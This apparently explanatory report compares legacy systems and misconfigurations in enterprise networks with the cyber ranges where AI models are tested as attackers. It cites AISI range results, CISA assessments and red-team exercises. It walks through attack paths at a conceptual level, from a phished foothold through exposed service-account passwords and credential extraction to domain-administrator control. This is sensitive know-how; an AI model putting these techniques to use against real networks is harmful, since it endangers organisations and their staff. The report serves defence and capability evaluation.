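# Legacy Systems and Misconfigurations in Real Enterprise Networks and in Cyber Ranges

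## Enterprise networks, cyber ranges and how AI attackers are tested

An enterprise network is the collection of computers, user accounts and connections that an organisation uses for its daily work. A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines that imitates an enterprise network, built so that people or programs can attack it without harming anyone. Governments, companies and universities use ranges mostly to train staff. More recently, organisations that assess AI models for dangerous abilities, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), have begun to use models as attackers in ranges and record how far they get.

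Those records matter because people treat them as evidence about real companies. Whether that is fair depends on how closely a range resembles an ordinary firm's network.

### An ordinary company network

Tarn Fittings is a fictional company with a network typical of a mid-sized manufacturer. The company makes plumbing parts, employs 600 people at a head office and a factory, and has had a network since the late 1990s. Staff work on laptops, and about forty servers store shared files, run the accounts program and track stock. Tarn moved its email to a cloud service (computers that another company owns and rents out) a few years ago. A contractor set up the online shop in a second cloud account that nobody at Tarn fully understands. Staff sign in from home through a remote-access gateway, an internet-facing device at the edge of the network.

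Nearly all of this depends on Active Directory, Microsoft's database of users, computers, groups and permissions. CISA (2024), the American government's cyber security agency, calls it the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks. The users and computers that share one database form a domain, and the servers that hold the database are called domain controllers. Each controller keeps a complete copy of the domain's data and passes every change on to the others, according to Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview*. When a clerk at Tarn types her password, a domain controller checks it, and that single sign-in gives her access to all the files, printers and programs her groups are allowed to use.

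The domain administrators group is far more powerful than the other groups. According to Microsoft, it has administrator rights by default on every computer that joins the domain, including the domain controllers, so a single account in the group gives administrator access to all of Tarn's laptops and servers. Two or three people need that access, but Tarn has given it to eleven, one of whom has retired. According to *Chapter 14. Security*, part of a Manning textbook on Active Directory, most organisations grant domain-administrator rights widely for historical reasons, because employees needed them to do any administration at all in the Windows NT of the mid-1990s.

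Tarn's backup software signs in to every server each night through a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Microsoft now offers managed service accounts, whose passwords Windows changes automatically. Tarn's account is the older kind, and resetting its password by hand risks stopping the backup software, so nobody has changed it since 2012. Because the software has to read everything, an engineer also made the account an administrator on every server.

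An example of a legacy system is a factory office computer that runs the test bench for pressure valves. Microsoft stopped supporting its version of Windows years ago, the supplier of the test software went out of business, and staff are afraid to switch it off.

An old machine can weaken the security of other parts of a network. A domain controller normally requires a user to prove knowledge of a password before it sends back anything encrypted with that password, but Active Directory has an option to skip this proof. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises*, written jointly by six government agencies from five countries, explains that the option exists only for systems that cannot use Kerberos, the sign-in protocol that Active Directory relies on. If an administrator turns it on for an account to keep an old program running, anyone with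 a connection to the domain can request the encrypted reply for that account and take as long as they like to guess the password.

### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an intruder sends Tarn's sales team a link to a fake sign-in page and one clerk types in her password. The gateway requires only a password, so the intruder can now connect to the network as her. Her account is the intruder's foothold, the security term for the first machine or account an attacker controls inside a network.

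The intruder next explores the network from the clerk's account. The account has no special rights, but every user of Active Directory has enough permission to find weaknesses in it, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, and intruders sometimes come to understand a directory better than the organisation that owns it. They also search shared folders for stored passwords. At Tarn, the intruder finds a script that an engineer wrote in 2014 to restart the backup software, with the service account's password in plain text on the fourth line.

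The password gives the intruder more privileges, since the backup account can do things that the clerk cannot. It also lets the intruder move between machines, because the account is an administrator on all the servers. An IT manager signed in to one of them that morning to fix a print queue. He is one of the eleven domain administrators, and Windows still holds his credentials in memory, where an administrator of that server can extract them. The agencies' first principle for protecting powerful accounts is never to expose their credentials to less protected machines, but Tarn is unaware of it. The intruder uses the manager's credentials to become a domain administrator.

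From there, the intruder can reach the rest of the firm's systems, including email, file servers and accounting software. They can often reach the cloud too, if the company has linked its directory to Microsoft's cloud sign-in service. Removing the intruder can be very difficult. The agencies mention intruders who stayed in a directory for months or years, and remedies that range from resetting every password to rebuilding Active Directory.

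The chain from the clerk's account to the domain administrator's is an attack path. This one relied on misconfigurations (an account with too many rights) and bad habits (a password in a script), and involved no vulnerability, which is a software flaw that a patch would fix. Another intruder might have broken into the unsupported test-bench machine through a software flaw and joined the same path halfway along. The stages do not run in a straight line, because each new account gives the intruder a reason to look around again.

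Multi-step attack chains are easy to miss, even for the people who run the system. AISI reported a case in which a misconfiguration let an ordinary user reach other people's workloads and data by chaining five separate steps. An AI model found the path for less than £150 in usage costs. AISI's engineers could follow it easily but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

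Every stage of the intrusion leaves traces. A clerk's account reading hundreds of shared folders at three in the morning looks unusual in a log. A company with a security team or monitoring software has a chance of stopping the intruder at that point, but nobody reads the logs that Tarn keeps.

### Penetration tests and directory audits

A company can check whether it is vulnerable to such attacks by paying for a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on its systems. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. One of the definitions collected in *Penetration testing*, from the US standards institute NIST, adds that testers often launch real attacks on real systems and data, and that most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities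 that together give more access than any single one.

An external test starts from the internet, while an internal test starts with a foothold, usually an ordinary account or a laptop plugged in at head office, and measures how far someone could get from there. In both cases the testers have limited time and must not disrupt the business, and they report only the paths they find. A tester who becomes domain administrator on the second day may have little reason to look for other ways to get there.

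A directory audit involves no attack. A program reads the contents and settings of Active Directory and lists dangers such as old passwords, administrator groups with too many members, and permissions that let one account take over another. The Australian agency and its partners recommend PingCastle and Purple Knight, which report on a directory's security, and BloodHound, which maps the relationships between accounts and machines. Criminals can use BloodHound's maps too. An audit covers every account in the directory, which no penetration test does, but it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the weaknesses it lists, and it doesn't check anything outside the directory, such as a script that contains a password.

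### From single puzzles to cyber ranges

Evaluators first tested AI models' hacking skills on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are much smaller than a company network. In a CTF, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable server and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the format suits automatic testing because a program can grade an attempt by checking whether the string matches. The grade is all or nothing, so evaluators often add checkpoints to see how far a model got before it failed.

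Ghanem criticizes CTFs for usually lacking several features of company networks. Most CTFs run only Linux, while offices run largely on Windows. They consist of a handful of containers (lightweight packages that each behave like a small computer) on a flat network where every machine can see every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole network. They contain few red herrings and rarely any realistic monitoring. They also leave out the long, dull work of exploring a large network because human players wouldn't enjoy it, though Ghanem suspects that this work would reveal some of the most informative differences between models and people.

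NIST's *Cyber Ranges* defines ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's local network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its ranges from virtual machines, so its staff can mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network, and scatter information around it. A document on one machine may reveal how another part of the network is laid out, so the attacker has to backtrack and use what it learned in one place elsewhere. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that it did so in 6 of 10 attempts in later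 tests.

These ranges leave out the first stage of an intrusion, as an internal penetration test does. Ghanem told his audience that the institute's designs assume the attacker already has a foothold, because there are many ways to get one and the interesting part is what happens next.

Safety is the obvious reason to test AI attackers in a cyber range rather than on a real network. An AI attacker may crash a machine that a production network needs, or break into one that belongs to somebody else. In a range, evaluators can install unpatched software and let the model attack it freely.

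Evaluators also need to repeat each test, because AI models do not behave the same way every time and one success or failure proves little. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges for measuring AI attackers, ran each system three times under the same conditions and found that results varied. A company's network is hard to use for repeated tests because it changes every week and its owners will fix whatever the first attacker finds. A range can be reset to its starting state before the next model is tested. Speed also matters, because AISI often has only a short time to test a new model before its release.

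The builder of a cyber range knows its weaknesses, having put them there, and can therefore report that a model completed 16 of 32 steps. Production networks can't be scored this way because no complete list of their weaknesses exists. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent of their own on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The AI agents produced more false positives, or reports of weaknesses that don't exist, than the professionals did. On a live network a person has to investigate each report, whereas in a range it can be checked immediately against the list of known weaknesses.

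### Easier or harder than the real thing

This control distorts the results, but evaluators and sceptics disagree about the direction. AISI considers its ranges easier targets than real environments because they have no active defenders, lack the defensive software that companies often run, and don't penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concludes from Mythos Preview's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. Whether it could attack well-defended ones remains uncertain. Some newer ranges are designed to close this gap. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents defend the network while another AI agent attacks it.

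The opposite answer is that a range can be harder to attack than a real network, as Tarn's backup script suggests. A range is usually a set of freshly installed systems plus the weaknesses that its builders chose to add. It does not contain a retired administrator's working account unless a builder adds one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners blame Active Directory's exposure partly on tangled permissions that organisations overlook and on support for outdated protocols, and both tend to get worse with age. If a range has one path to domain administrator and Tarn has thirty, a model that fails in the range might still succeed at Tarn.

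Both answers could be right, because a real company may have both more weaknesses and more people monitoring its network than any cyber range. The size of the company's network also complicates the comparison. Ghanem describes an attack on a corporate network as open-ended exploration in which a chain of vulnerabilities may lead nowhere. A network of eight thousand machines therefore offers an attacker more openings than one of eighty, but also many more dead ends.

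Neglect is the easier of the two quantities to count. Penetration testers write up what they find, auditors score directories, and researchers scan the internet for old software. But their figures are hard to compare without knowing what each source counts as a weakness and whether it calculates rates per machine or per company.

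## What it means for a network to be weak

Security specialists use the same few terms in wider and narrower senses, so two auditors could examine Tarn's network on the same day and report very different but defensible numbers of weaknesses. One might count only missing patches, while the other might also count the eleven domain administrators, the backup password from 2012 and the test-bench computer.

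### Vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and weak credentials

The word "vulnerability" causes most of the confusion. NIST's glossary page *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions from different publications. The most common is a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger, which would include a password on a sticky note. A much narrower definition covers only errors, flaws or mistakes in computer software that permit or cause unintended behaviour.

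The narrow sense comes from the NIST programme that checks whether security scanners follow a common standard. NIST's glossary page *misconfiguration* explains that the institute generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities but that this programme keeps them separate. A report that finds "no vulnerabilities" at Tarn may therefore have left out every bad permission in the directory.

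The narrow sense of "vulnerability" is better for comparing networks because it separates problems that different people have to fix. A program's maker fixes a vulnerability with a patch. A misconfiguration is a setting or permission that makes correctly working software unsafe, and usually only the network's owner can correct it. "Weakness" is the general word for anything an attacker can use.

Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) exclude some flaws. The organisations that assign the numbers should not give one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available, so a flaw in a program that Tarn's staff wrote won't appear. They also must not number flaws created deliberately for teaching or research. If the builders of a cyber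 range write their own web application and put a flaw in it, a scanner that only checks for flaws with CVE numbers will miss it.

Some weaknesses are useful features that also give an attacker a way in, rather than flaws or bad settings. Scarfone and Mell (2010) call this software feature misuse in *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*. Their example is an email program that displays web-style links, which lets a criminal disguise the address of a malicious site. Switching the feature off would take away something users want, whereas a configuration setting, as Scarfone and Mell define it, affects only security. Tarn's directory has such a feature, since any clerk's account can search it.

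Scarfone and Mell conclude that every system has weaknesses, possibly dozens or hundreds. The most secure setting can still be a bad choice. Locking an account after one wrong password would stop guessing, but it would also lock out everyone who mistypes, and an attacker could lock out the whole staff by entering one wrong password for each account. Any count of misconfigurations therefore depends on somebody's judgement about which compromises are acceptable.

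*CWE-1391*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, describes weak credentials as keys or passwords that an attacker can calculate, derive, reuse or guess. They include default passwords that are the same on every copy of a product and passwords that differ between copies but follow a predictable pattern.

A weak credential is easy to confuse with an exposed one. If Tarn's backup password were thirty random characters long, nobody could guess it, but the intruder could still read it in the script. The weakness would then be a misconfiguration, the permission that lets every clerk open the folder. Similarly, a rule that allows six-letter passwords is a misconfiguration, while a six-letter password is a weak credential. Tightening the rule doesn't remove existing short passwords, so Tarn could fix the misconfiguration and still have weak credentials.

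### Legacy systems and technical debt

Governments disagree about what makes a system "legacy". The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) deliberately leaves out age. It covers systems whose continued use creates a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk and which their owners can no longer support or secure effectively or economically. A system qualifies if it crosses the threshold on any one of seven criteria, which include lack of support from the maker, lapsed contracts, a shortage of people who understand the system, and reliance on another legacy system.

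Australia's definition is narrower. According to the Australian Government Architecture's *Managing the risks of legacy IT*, a product must be out of support or at the end of its life, and must also meet a further condition, such as being impractical to update or too costly to keep. Suppose Tarn has a stock program that its maker still supports and that takes its data from the test bench. The program could be a legacy system in Britain because it relies on the test bench, but it wouldn't be one in Australia.

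These differences affect published figures. Computer Weekly reported an estimate by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that 28% of the UK central government's systems were legacy in 2024. The committee used an older definition, and the share could rise or fall under the new one even if no systems were replaced. For an attacker, the important part of all these definitions is that a legacy system is still in use after its maker stopped supporting it with security fixes, or is too old to secure by normal means.

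Technical debt causes weakness, but an attacker can't exploit it directly. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea while working on financial software, and wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992) that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." The debt lets a team deliver sooner and does little harm if the team soon rewrites the code. Otherwise, every minute spent on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, which can eventually bring an organisation to a standstill.

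Cunningham later explained the metaphor in a 2009 video, which Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. He meant that programmers should write code that reflects their current, partial understanding and revise it as they learn. He said he had never favoured writing code poorly with the intention of improving it later, which is a common reading of the metaphor. Common usage has since become broader. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in a computing magazine, applies the term to shortcuts that engineers take under pressures such as release dates and the cost of tools.

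In a network, technical debt is postponed work that makes a system harder to change or secure now. Newer systems can have it too. Tarn's online shop is fairly new, but it already has technical debt because the contractor left no documentation. The missing documentation doesn't give an attacker access, but when somebody finds an unsafe setting in the shop, nobody will know whether it is safe to change.

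### Hard cases

Windows domain controllers show how a supported system can be unsafe as delivered. When a user connects to a service, a controller issues a ticket encrypted with a key made from the service account's password. For years, controllers by default encrypted many of these tickets with an old cipher called RC4, which let an attacker guess the password from a ticket much faster. An auditor in 2025 would probably have listed this as a misconfiguration, even though every controller was working as Microsoft intended.

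Microsoft has since given the problem a CVE number and changed the default in stages. The January 2026 updates did not fix it on their own. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* told administrators to turn on "enforcement mode" by hand, so a scanner that checked only for the update could have reported a vulnerable domain as safe. From April, controllers used a stronger cipher by default for accounts with no explicit encryption setting, according to Microsoft's *Phase 2 of Kerberos RC4 hardening begins*. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) announced that the July updates made enforcement the only supported mode.

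The CVE Program's rules support Microsoft's change of category. Under them, insecure defaults should generally count as vulnerabilities, others should normally accept a supplier's decision that a vulnerability exists, and a well-documented change by an authorised user should not count as one. The category therefore depends on who chose the setting. The RC4 default was a vulnerability because Microsoft chose it. If a Tarn engineer had expressly selected RC4 for the backup account, that would have been a misconfiguration, and the new default would not have replaced it in April.

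If Tarn unplugs its test-bench computer from the network, the machine is still a legacy system, and its old version of Windows still contains vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's rules, being out of support is not itself a vulnerability, but flaws in unsupported products can still receive CVE numbers. A vulnerability does harm only if an attacker can reach it and is capable of exploiting it, as the engineers' association IEEE points out. The intruder who phished the clerk has no path to this computer, although somebody in the factory with a USB stick might. The computer belongs in an inventory of legacy systems, but it shouldn't count as a weakness that a remote attacker can use while it is disconnected.

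A permission that was right ten years ago is harder to classify. Suppose that in 2016 Tarn gave an engineer the right to reset anyone's password because its help desk was short of staff. She now works in purchasing and still has that right. Although the original decision was sensible and neither the software nor the permission has changed, the permission is now a misconfiguration because it lets someone in purchasing take over a manager's account, which nobody intends.

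Weaknesses of this kind can arise without any change to a system. Scarfone and Mell give the example of the protocol that matches addresses on a local network, which accepts every reply it receives without checking it. By 2010 its designers' assumptions were more than 25 years old, and threats had changed a great deal. The CVE Program allows for a similar case, in which faster computers make an old cipher unsafe. An outdated permission is harder to spot than an outdated cipher. A directory audit can list everyone who can reset passwords, but only someone who knows the engineer's current job can tell that she shouldn't be on the list.

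### Five measures of weakness

Surveys also differ in what they divide by. The simplest measure is prevalence, the share of organisations that have a given weakness at least once:

*prevalence = organisations with the weakness ÷ organisations examined*

Prevalence counts a company once, whether it has one guessable service-account password or fifty. Large organisations therefore tend to look worse on this measure, since they have more accounts that could have a guessable password.

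Weakness density takes account of size:

*weakness density = usable weaknesses ÷ hosts*

A host is any computer or similar device on the network. A weakness is usable if an attacker could reach and exploit it from a position they hold or could gain. Scanners often can't tell whether a weakness is usable, so densities from scanner reports may be too high.

Neither of these measures shows whether weaknesses connect. To see that, imagine a map on which each point is a position an attacker might hold, such as the clerk's account or control of a server, and each arrow is a weakness that leads from one position to another. An attack path exists if the arrows lead from the starting point to the target:

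*existence of an attack path = 1 if at least one chain of weaknesses leads from start to target, otherwise 0*

Whether a network is weak depends on where the attacker starts. Tarn may have an attack path from a clerk's account but none from the open internet, so an internal penetration test and an external one can give opposite results and both be correct.

The number of independent paths shows how much work it would take to protect the target:

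*independent paths = the largest number of chains from start to target that share no weakness*

Counting every path would be misleading. If 500 laptops all lead to the same service account with a weak password, one new password closes all 500 paths. When each weakness is a single arrow on the map, the number of independent paths equals the smallest number of repairs that would cut off the target, by a result in graph theory called Menger's theorem. A network with three independent paths therefore needs at least three repairs.

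Findability describes how much searching an attacker has to do:

*findability = usable weaknesses ÷ items the attacker must examine*

An item might be a host, an account or a shared folder. The denominator of this fraction is the hardest quantity to determine, because a shared folder could count as one item or as the forty thousand files inside it. Findability is useful only for comparing networks whose items were counted in the same way.

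### A firm and a range compared

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 hosts and 200 service accounts. Forty of the hosts are missing a patch, but a firewall keeps attackers away from them. One service account has a weak password and is a domain administrator. A hypothetical cyber range has ten hosts and five accounts, and its builders planted six weaknesses that form a single chain. In both networks, the attacker starts with an ordinary user's account and wants to control the domain.

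At the firm, the attacker can become a domain administrator through one weakness, by requesting a ticket for the service account and guessing its password. In the range, the attacker has to exploit all six weaknesses in the right order.

By density, though, the range is much weaker. It has six usable weaknesses on ten hosts, or 0.6 per host, while the firm has one on a thousand, or 0.001, so the range is 600 times as dense. A scanner that also counted the firm's forty unreachable hosts would give the firm a density of 0.041, 41 times too high but still far below the range's.

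Weaknesses are also easier to find in the range. One of the firm's 1,200 hosts and accounts has a usable weakness, or about 0.08%, compared with six of the range's fifteen, or 40%. An attacker who picks hosts and accounts at random in the range will soon find something useful, though it may not be the next link in the chain. At the firm, the same attacker could spend days on machines with no usable weakness.

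An experienced attacker who knows that service accounts often have weak passwords will check those 200 accounts first. They can request all the tickets with a few commands and use a program to guess the passwords. The fraction gives equal weight to an item that takes a second to check and one that takes an hour, so it exaggerates the difficulty for a skilled attacker.

Now suppose the firm buys a competitor, and an engineer opens the firewall so that the two offices can share files. This makes the forty unpatched hosts reachable. Five of them hold backup copies of a domain controller, including everyone's password data, so an attacker who breaks into any of the five can take over the domain. There are now six independent paths to control of the domain.

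| Measure | Range | Firm | Firm after the firewall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable weaknesses per host | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Attack path exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent paths | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Weaknesses on the shortest path | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Findability | 40% | 0.08% | 3.4% |

Prevalence can't separate the networks at all. A survey that asked whether each had a route to domain administrator would record "yes" every time.

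The range is weaker in that its flaws are denser and easier to find, even after the firewall change. The firm is weaker in that its shortest attack path is shorter and, after the change, it also has more independent paths. An AI model that gets stuck after four of the six steps in the range has failed there, but it might take over the firm if it knows how to guess service-account passwords. A model that completes the range might also fail at the firm because it has never had to search through so many useless machines.

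### How weaknesses accumulate

The firewall change is a typical way for a network to become weaker. The engineer had a good reason to open the firewall and would have needed a separate reason, probably months later, to close it again. Staff are quick to complain when they lack access they need but rarely complain about having too much, so exceptions like this tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed.

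Mergers bring in weaknesses that the buyer didn't choose and may not know about. An essay quoted by the software blog DonationCoder lists buying a company with heavy technical debt as one way an organisation takes on such debt unknowingly. The essay is about software, but the same thing can happen with networks. The quickest way to let two workforces cooperate is to make each company's directory trust the other's accounts, and a weak password at the smaller company may then be a way into the larger one.

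Staff turnover removes the knowledge needed to clean up a network. According to *Legacy system*, an archived Wikipedia article, the people who understood an old system retire or forget, their successors never learn it, and the documentation is often missing. The article mentions the airline Comair, whose ageing crew-scheduling system failed in 2004 when it hit a limit that nobody in the company knew about. At Tarn, changing the backup password was a small job in 2012, when the engineer who created the account could have listed everything that used it. Now someone would have to find out what uses the account before changing the password.

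Old software can also delay a security update for a whole domain. Microsoft warned that service accounts and applications that depend on RC4 tickets could have sign-in problems once enforcement began. An organisation with one such application has to replace it, work around the change, or put off the update for everyone. NIST's *Legacy Environment* describes the general situation, in which older systems communicate less securely and still need to exchange data with other systems.

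Companies often have sound reasons to leave an old system alone. TechTarget's *legacy system (legacy application)* explains that such a system usually still works and that daily business may depend on it. The British government's *Managing legacy technology* includes "retain (do nothing)" among the possible strategies. Plans to replace a system can make it worse in the meantime. In *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes what happens when a company announces a complete rewrite. The old program still runs the business and needs changes, but its developers know it will soon be obsolete and do as little as they can, so its technical debt continues to grow. Willison is writing from experience and offers no figures, but the same incentive would apply to an administrator who looks after a server that is due to be retired next year.

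A newly built network has none of this history, such as a firewall rule left over from a merger or a password that people are afraid to change. It still has weaknesses, because makers ship unsafe defaults. GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 504 vulnerabilities of that type.

A clean build also lacks the harmless leftovers that a company accumulates over twenty years, such as empty shared folders, accounts that no longer give access to anything, and servers whose purpose nobody remembers. This clutter can make attack paths harder to find, even as age creates new ones.

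## How often internal penetration tests reach domain administrator

Penetration testers find out in practice whether an outsider can follow an attack path through a cluttered old network. In an internal test, they start from a foothold, as AI models do in AISI's ranges, and usually aim to become domain administrators. The results of these tests are therefore the closest real-world counterpart to an AI model's score in a range.

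### Success rate and time

The success rate is the share of tests in which the testers become domain administrators. The time to domain administrator runs from the moment they have a foothold to the moment they control such an account. Testers with more time succeed more often, so a success rate means little without a time limit:

*success rate within t days = tests that reached domain administrator within t days ÷ tests that allowed at least t days*

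Suppose a security firm runs ten tests of five days each. Three reach domain administrator on the first day, two on the second, one on the third and one on the fourth, and the other three do not reach it. The success rate is 30% within one day, 50% within two and 70% within five. The firm could truthfully advertise that its successful tests took two days on average, but that average leaves out the three failures, and nobody knows how long those would have taken.

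Both figures depend on where the testers start and what the client restricts. A tester who starts with the account of the Tarn engineer who moved to purchasing can reset a manager's password in a minute, while one who starts with the clerk's account has to search the shared folders first. If Tarn asked the testers to leave its backup system alone for fear of breaking it, they would miss the path through the old script, which a criminal could still use.

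If the security staff know about a test and let it run, the result mostly reflects the state of the directory and the servers. If they are free to disconnect the testers' machines, it also reflects how alert they are. Testers who stop at the first path to domain administrator record how long that path took but learn nothing about the others.

Vendors don't use consistent names for these arrangements. According to SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), some use "red team" to mean an ordinary penetration test, others a full imitation of an adversary, and others a compliance check. SpecterOps, which sells such tests, starts them from an "assumed breach", in which the client gives the testers a foothold. Another company's red team might spend weeks trying to get one.

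### CISA's yearly assessments

CISA tests government bodies and operators of essential services through its Risk and Vulnerability Assessments. CISA and the US Coast Guard carried out 143 of them in the fiscal year ending September 2023 (CISA, 2024). The assessors work partly remotely and partly on site, looking for the easiest way into a network that won't disrupt its operations. They then give the organisation a report on the attack path and how to close it.

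CISA sorted the techniques that worked by the stage of the intrusion:

| Stage | Most common success | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Valid accounts, 41% | Links in phishing emails, 26% |
| Keeping access | Valid accounts, 42% | Hidden files and folders, 15% |
| Gaining privileges | Valid accounts, 45% | Process injection, 18% |
| Moving between machines | Pass the hash, 27% | Pass the ticket, 17% |

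A valid account is a real account that the assessors gained access to, for instance because it had a default or weak password or belonged to a former employee and was never removed. Process injection means running code inside another program. Passing the hash means signing in with the scrambled form of a password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. Passing the ticket means doing the same with a Kerberos ticket. The HIPAA Journal's *Valid Credentials Most Common Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure* reports that exploiting software vulnerabilities accounted for only about 6% of successful entries.

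The accompanying chart, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), labels these percentages success rates across 145 assessments (two more than in CISA's analysis). But the percentages for getting in add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the successes. The 41% for valid accounts is therefore not the share of networks that assessors entered that way.

They are all consistent with a total of 327 successes, 135 of which used valid accounts. Valid accounts may have worked in as many as 135 of the 143 assessments, or in far fewer if the assessors recorded several of these successes at the same organisation. The total averages more than two successes per assessment, so at some organisations the assessors kept going after finding a first way in.

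The HIPAA Journal went further and described the results as successful attacks by malicious actors, but assessors don't necessarily use the same techniques as criminals. For example, they avoid malware to limit the damage to the organisation they are testing.

The closest figure to a success rate in CISA's analysis comes from the Coast Guard, which assesses operators of maritime infrastructure. Its teams got into domain administrator accounts in 89% of their assessments by cracking password hashes, which means guessing passwords until one produces the same hash. They also found default passwords at 94.4% of the organisations. Both percentages would fit a group as small as 18 organisations, with domain administrator access at 16 and default passwords at 17.

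The 89% covers a single technique, so the overall success rate may have been higher. The sentence also omits the time allowed, and 89% within a week would be much worse for the operators than the same rate within three months.

CISA warns on its *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* page against treating any of these results as representative, because the sample is too small for a rigorous statistical picture of American organisations. Earlier samples were smaller, with 37 assessments in fiscal year 2020 (Vumetric, *CISA Releases Analysis of 2020 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, 2021) and 121 in 2022 (CISA, 2023).

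Changes between years are hard to interpret. The HIPAA Journal reported that the share of successful entries that used valid accounts fell from more than half in 2022 to 41% in 2023. Organisations may have managed their accounts better, but CISA may also have tested different organisations, or phishing may have worked more often, which would lower the share for valid accounts.

In its analysis of fiscal year 2020, CISA noted that many of the organisations had the same weaknesses and that most successes came from common methods such as phishing and default credentials. It repeated both points for 2023. That is the latest yearly analysis listed on CISA's page, so the figures are now three years old and describe networks before most organisations had to worry about AI attackers.

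### CISA's red teams

More recently, CISA has published accounts of red-team exercises at individual organisations. They show how the conditions of a test affect its result, but they contain no percentages.

In 2023, a CISA red team attacked a federal agency for eight months (Security Boulevard, 2024). CISA gives no notice of such exercises so that it can measure how long an intruder could remain in the network. The team broke in through an unpatched web server and took over a part of the network that ran Solaris, a Unix operating system. The team then got stuck because it had no credentials for the Windows part (CISA, 2024).

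The team got into the Windows network through a separate phishing attack, found unsecured administrator credentials there, and took control of the whole domain. From there it moved into an external partner organisation. The agency's defenders noticed nothing during this first phase. A five-day test confined to the Solaris machines would have failed, and its report might have falsely reassured the agency.

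Another red team took over the domain but did not get into the two sensitive business systems it then went after. Its target was a large operator of critical infrastructure with, in the words of CISA (2023), "a mature cyber posture". The team phished its way onto workstations at two sites and compromised a domain controller through a misconfigured server. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one business system, and according to CISA, the phase ended before the team could try a seemingly workable plan for the other. Domain administrator access is therefore a useful marker of how far testers got, but an attacker who has it may still have to work to reach sensitive systems.

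A CISA red team compromised another critical infrastructure organisation's domain with the help of a certificate it found on a shared drive. The exercise lasted three months, according to GBHackers' *CISA Details Red Team Assessment Including TTPs & Network Defense*. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the defenders detected much of the activity on their Linux machines only after CISA told them about the vulnerability the team had used to get in. The defenders took the compromised website off the internet but left its server running.

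The clearest comparison comes from two exercises that CISA ran at the same time, with results published in August 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the team used nearly identical methods against a government organisation and a water utility. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the outcomes.

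At the government organisation, the team found a web application with default credentials, sent phishing emails from an internal address and compromised four workstations. Security software raised alerts, but staff didn't respond effectively. They closed one alert as a false alarm because nobody could work out who owned the server, according to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the organisation learned of the compromise only when CISA told it afterwards.

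At the water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. The security staff cut off their workstations after about ten, two and twenty minutes, and the red team lost its access. CISA then switched to an assumed breach, in which the utility's IT staff ran the team's program on a machine set aside for it. The team then found a service account's password in plain text. The account had far more rights than it needed, and the team used it to take control of the domain.

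CISA recorded a success at the utility because it continued the exercise under assumed-breach rules after the third workstation went offline. If it had stopped then, it would have recorded a failure, so a survey could count the same network either way. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, gave the utility the better mark because its defenders were fast, but a success rate for reaching domain administrator would not measure their speed.

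After the restart, the utility's defenders still blocked an attempt to reach the network that controls its equipment, WaterISAC reported. CISA reported no zero-day vulnerability (a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about) in either organisation. The team relied on credentials, settings and permissions.

CISA's red teams compromised the domain at all five of these organisations. This does not show that they always succeed, because CISA chooses which exercises to write about, and one in which the testers made no progress would make a less instructive report.

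### Figures from companies that sell security

Commercial testers see many more networks than CISA's red teams, but they publish much less about how they count. TechTarget's *Top 10 vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2025* (2026) advertises a report on more than 250 penetration tests at over 150 organisations. The report counts misconfigurations as vulnerabilities, and they made up 58% of the total. TechTarget doesn't name the company that ran the tests, so readers can't check what it sells or how it classifies findings.

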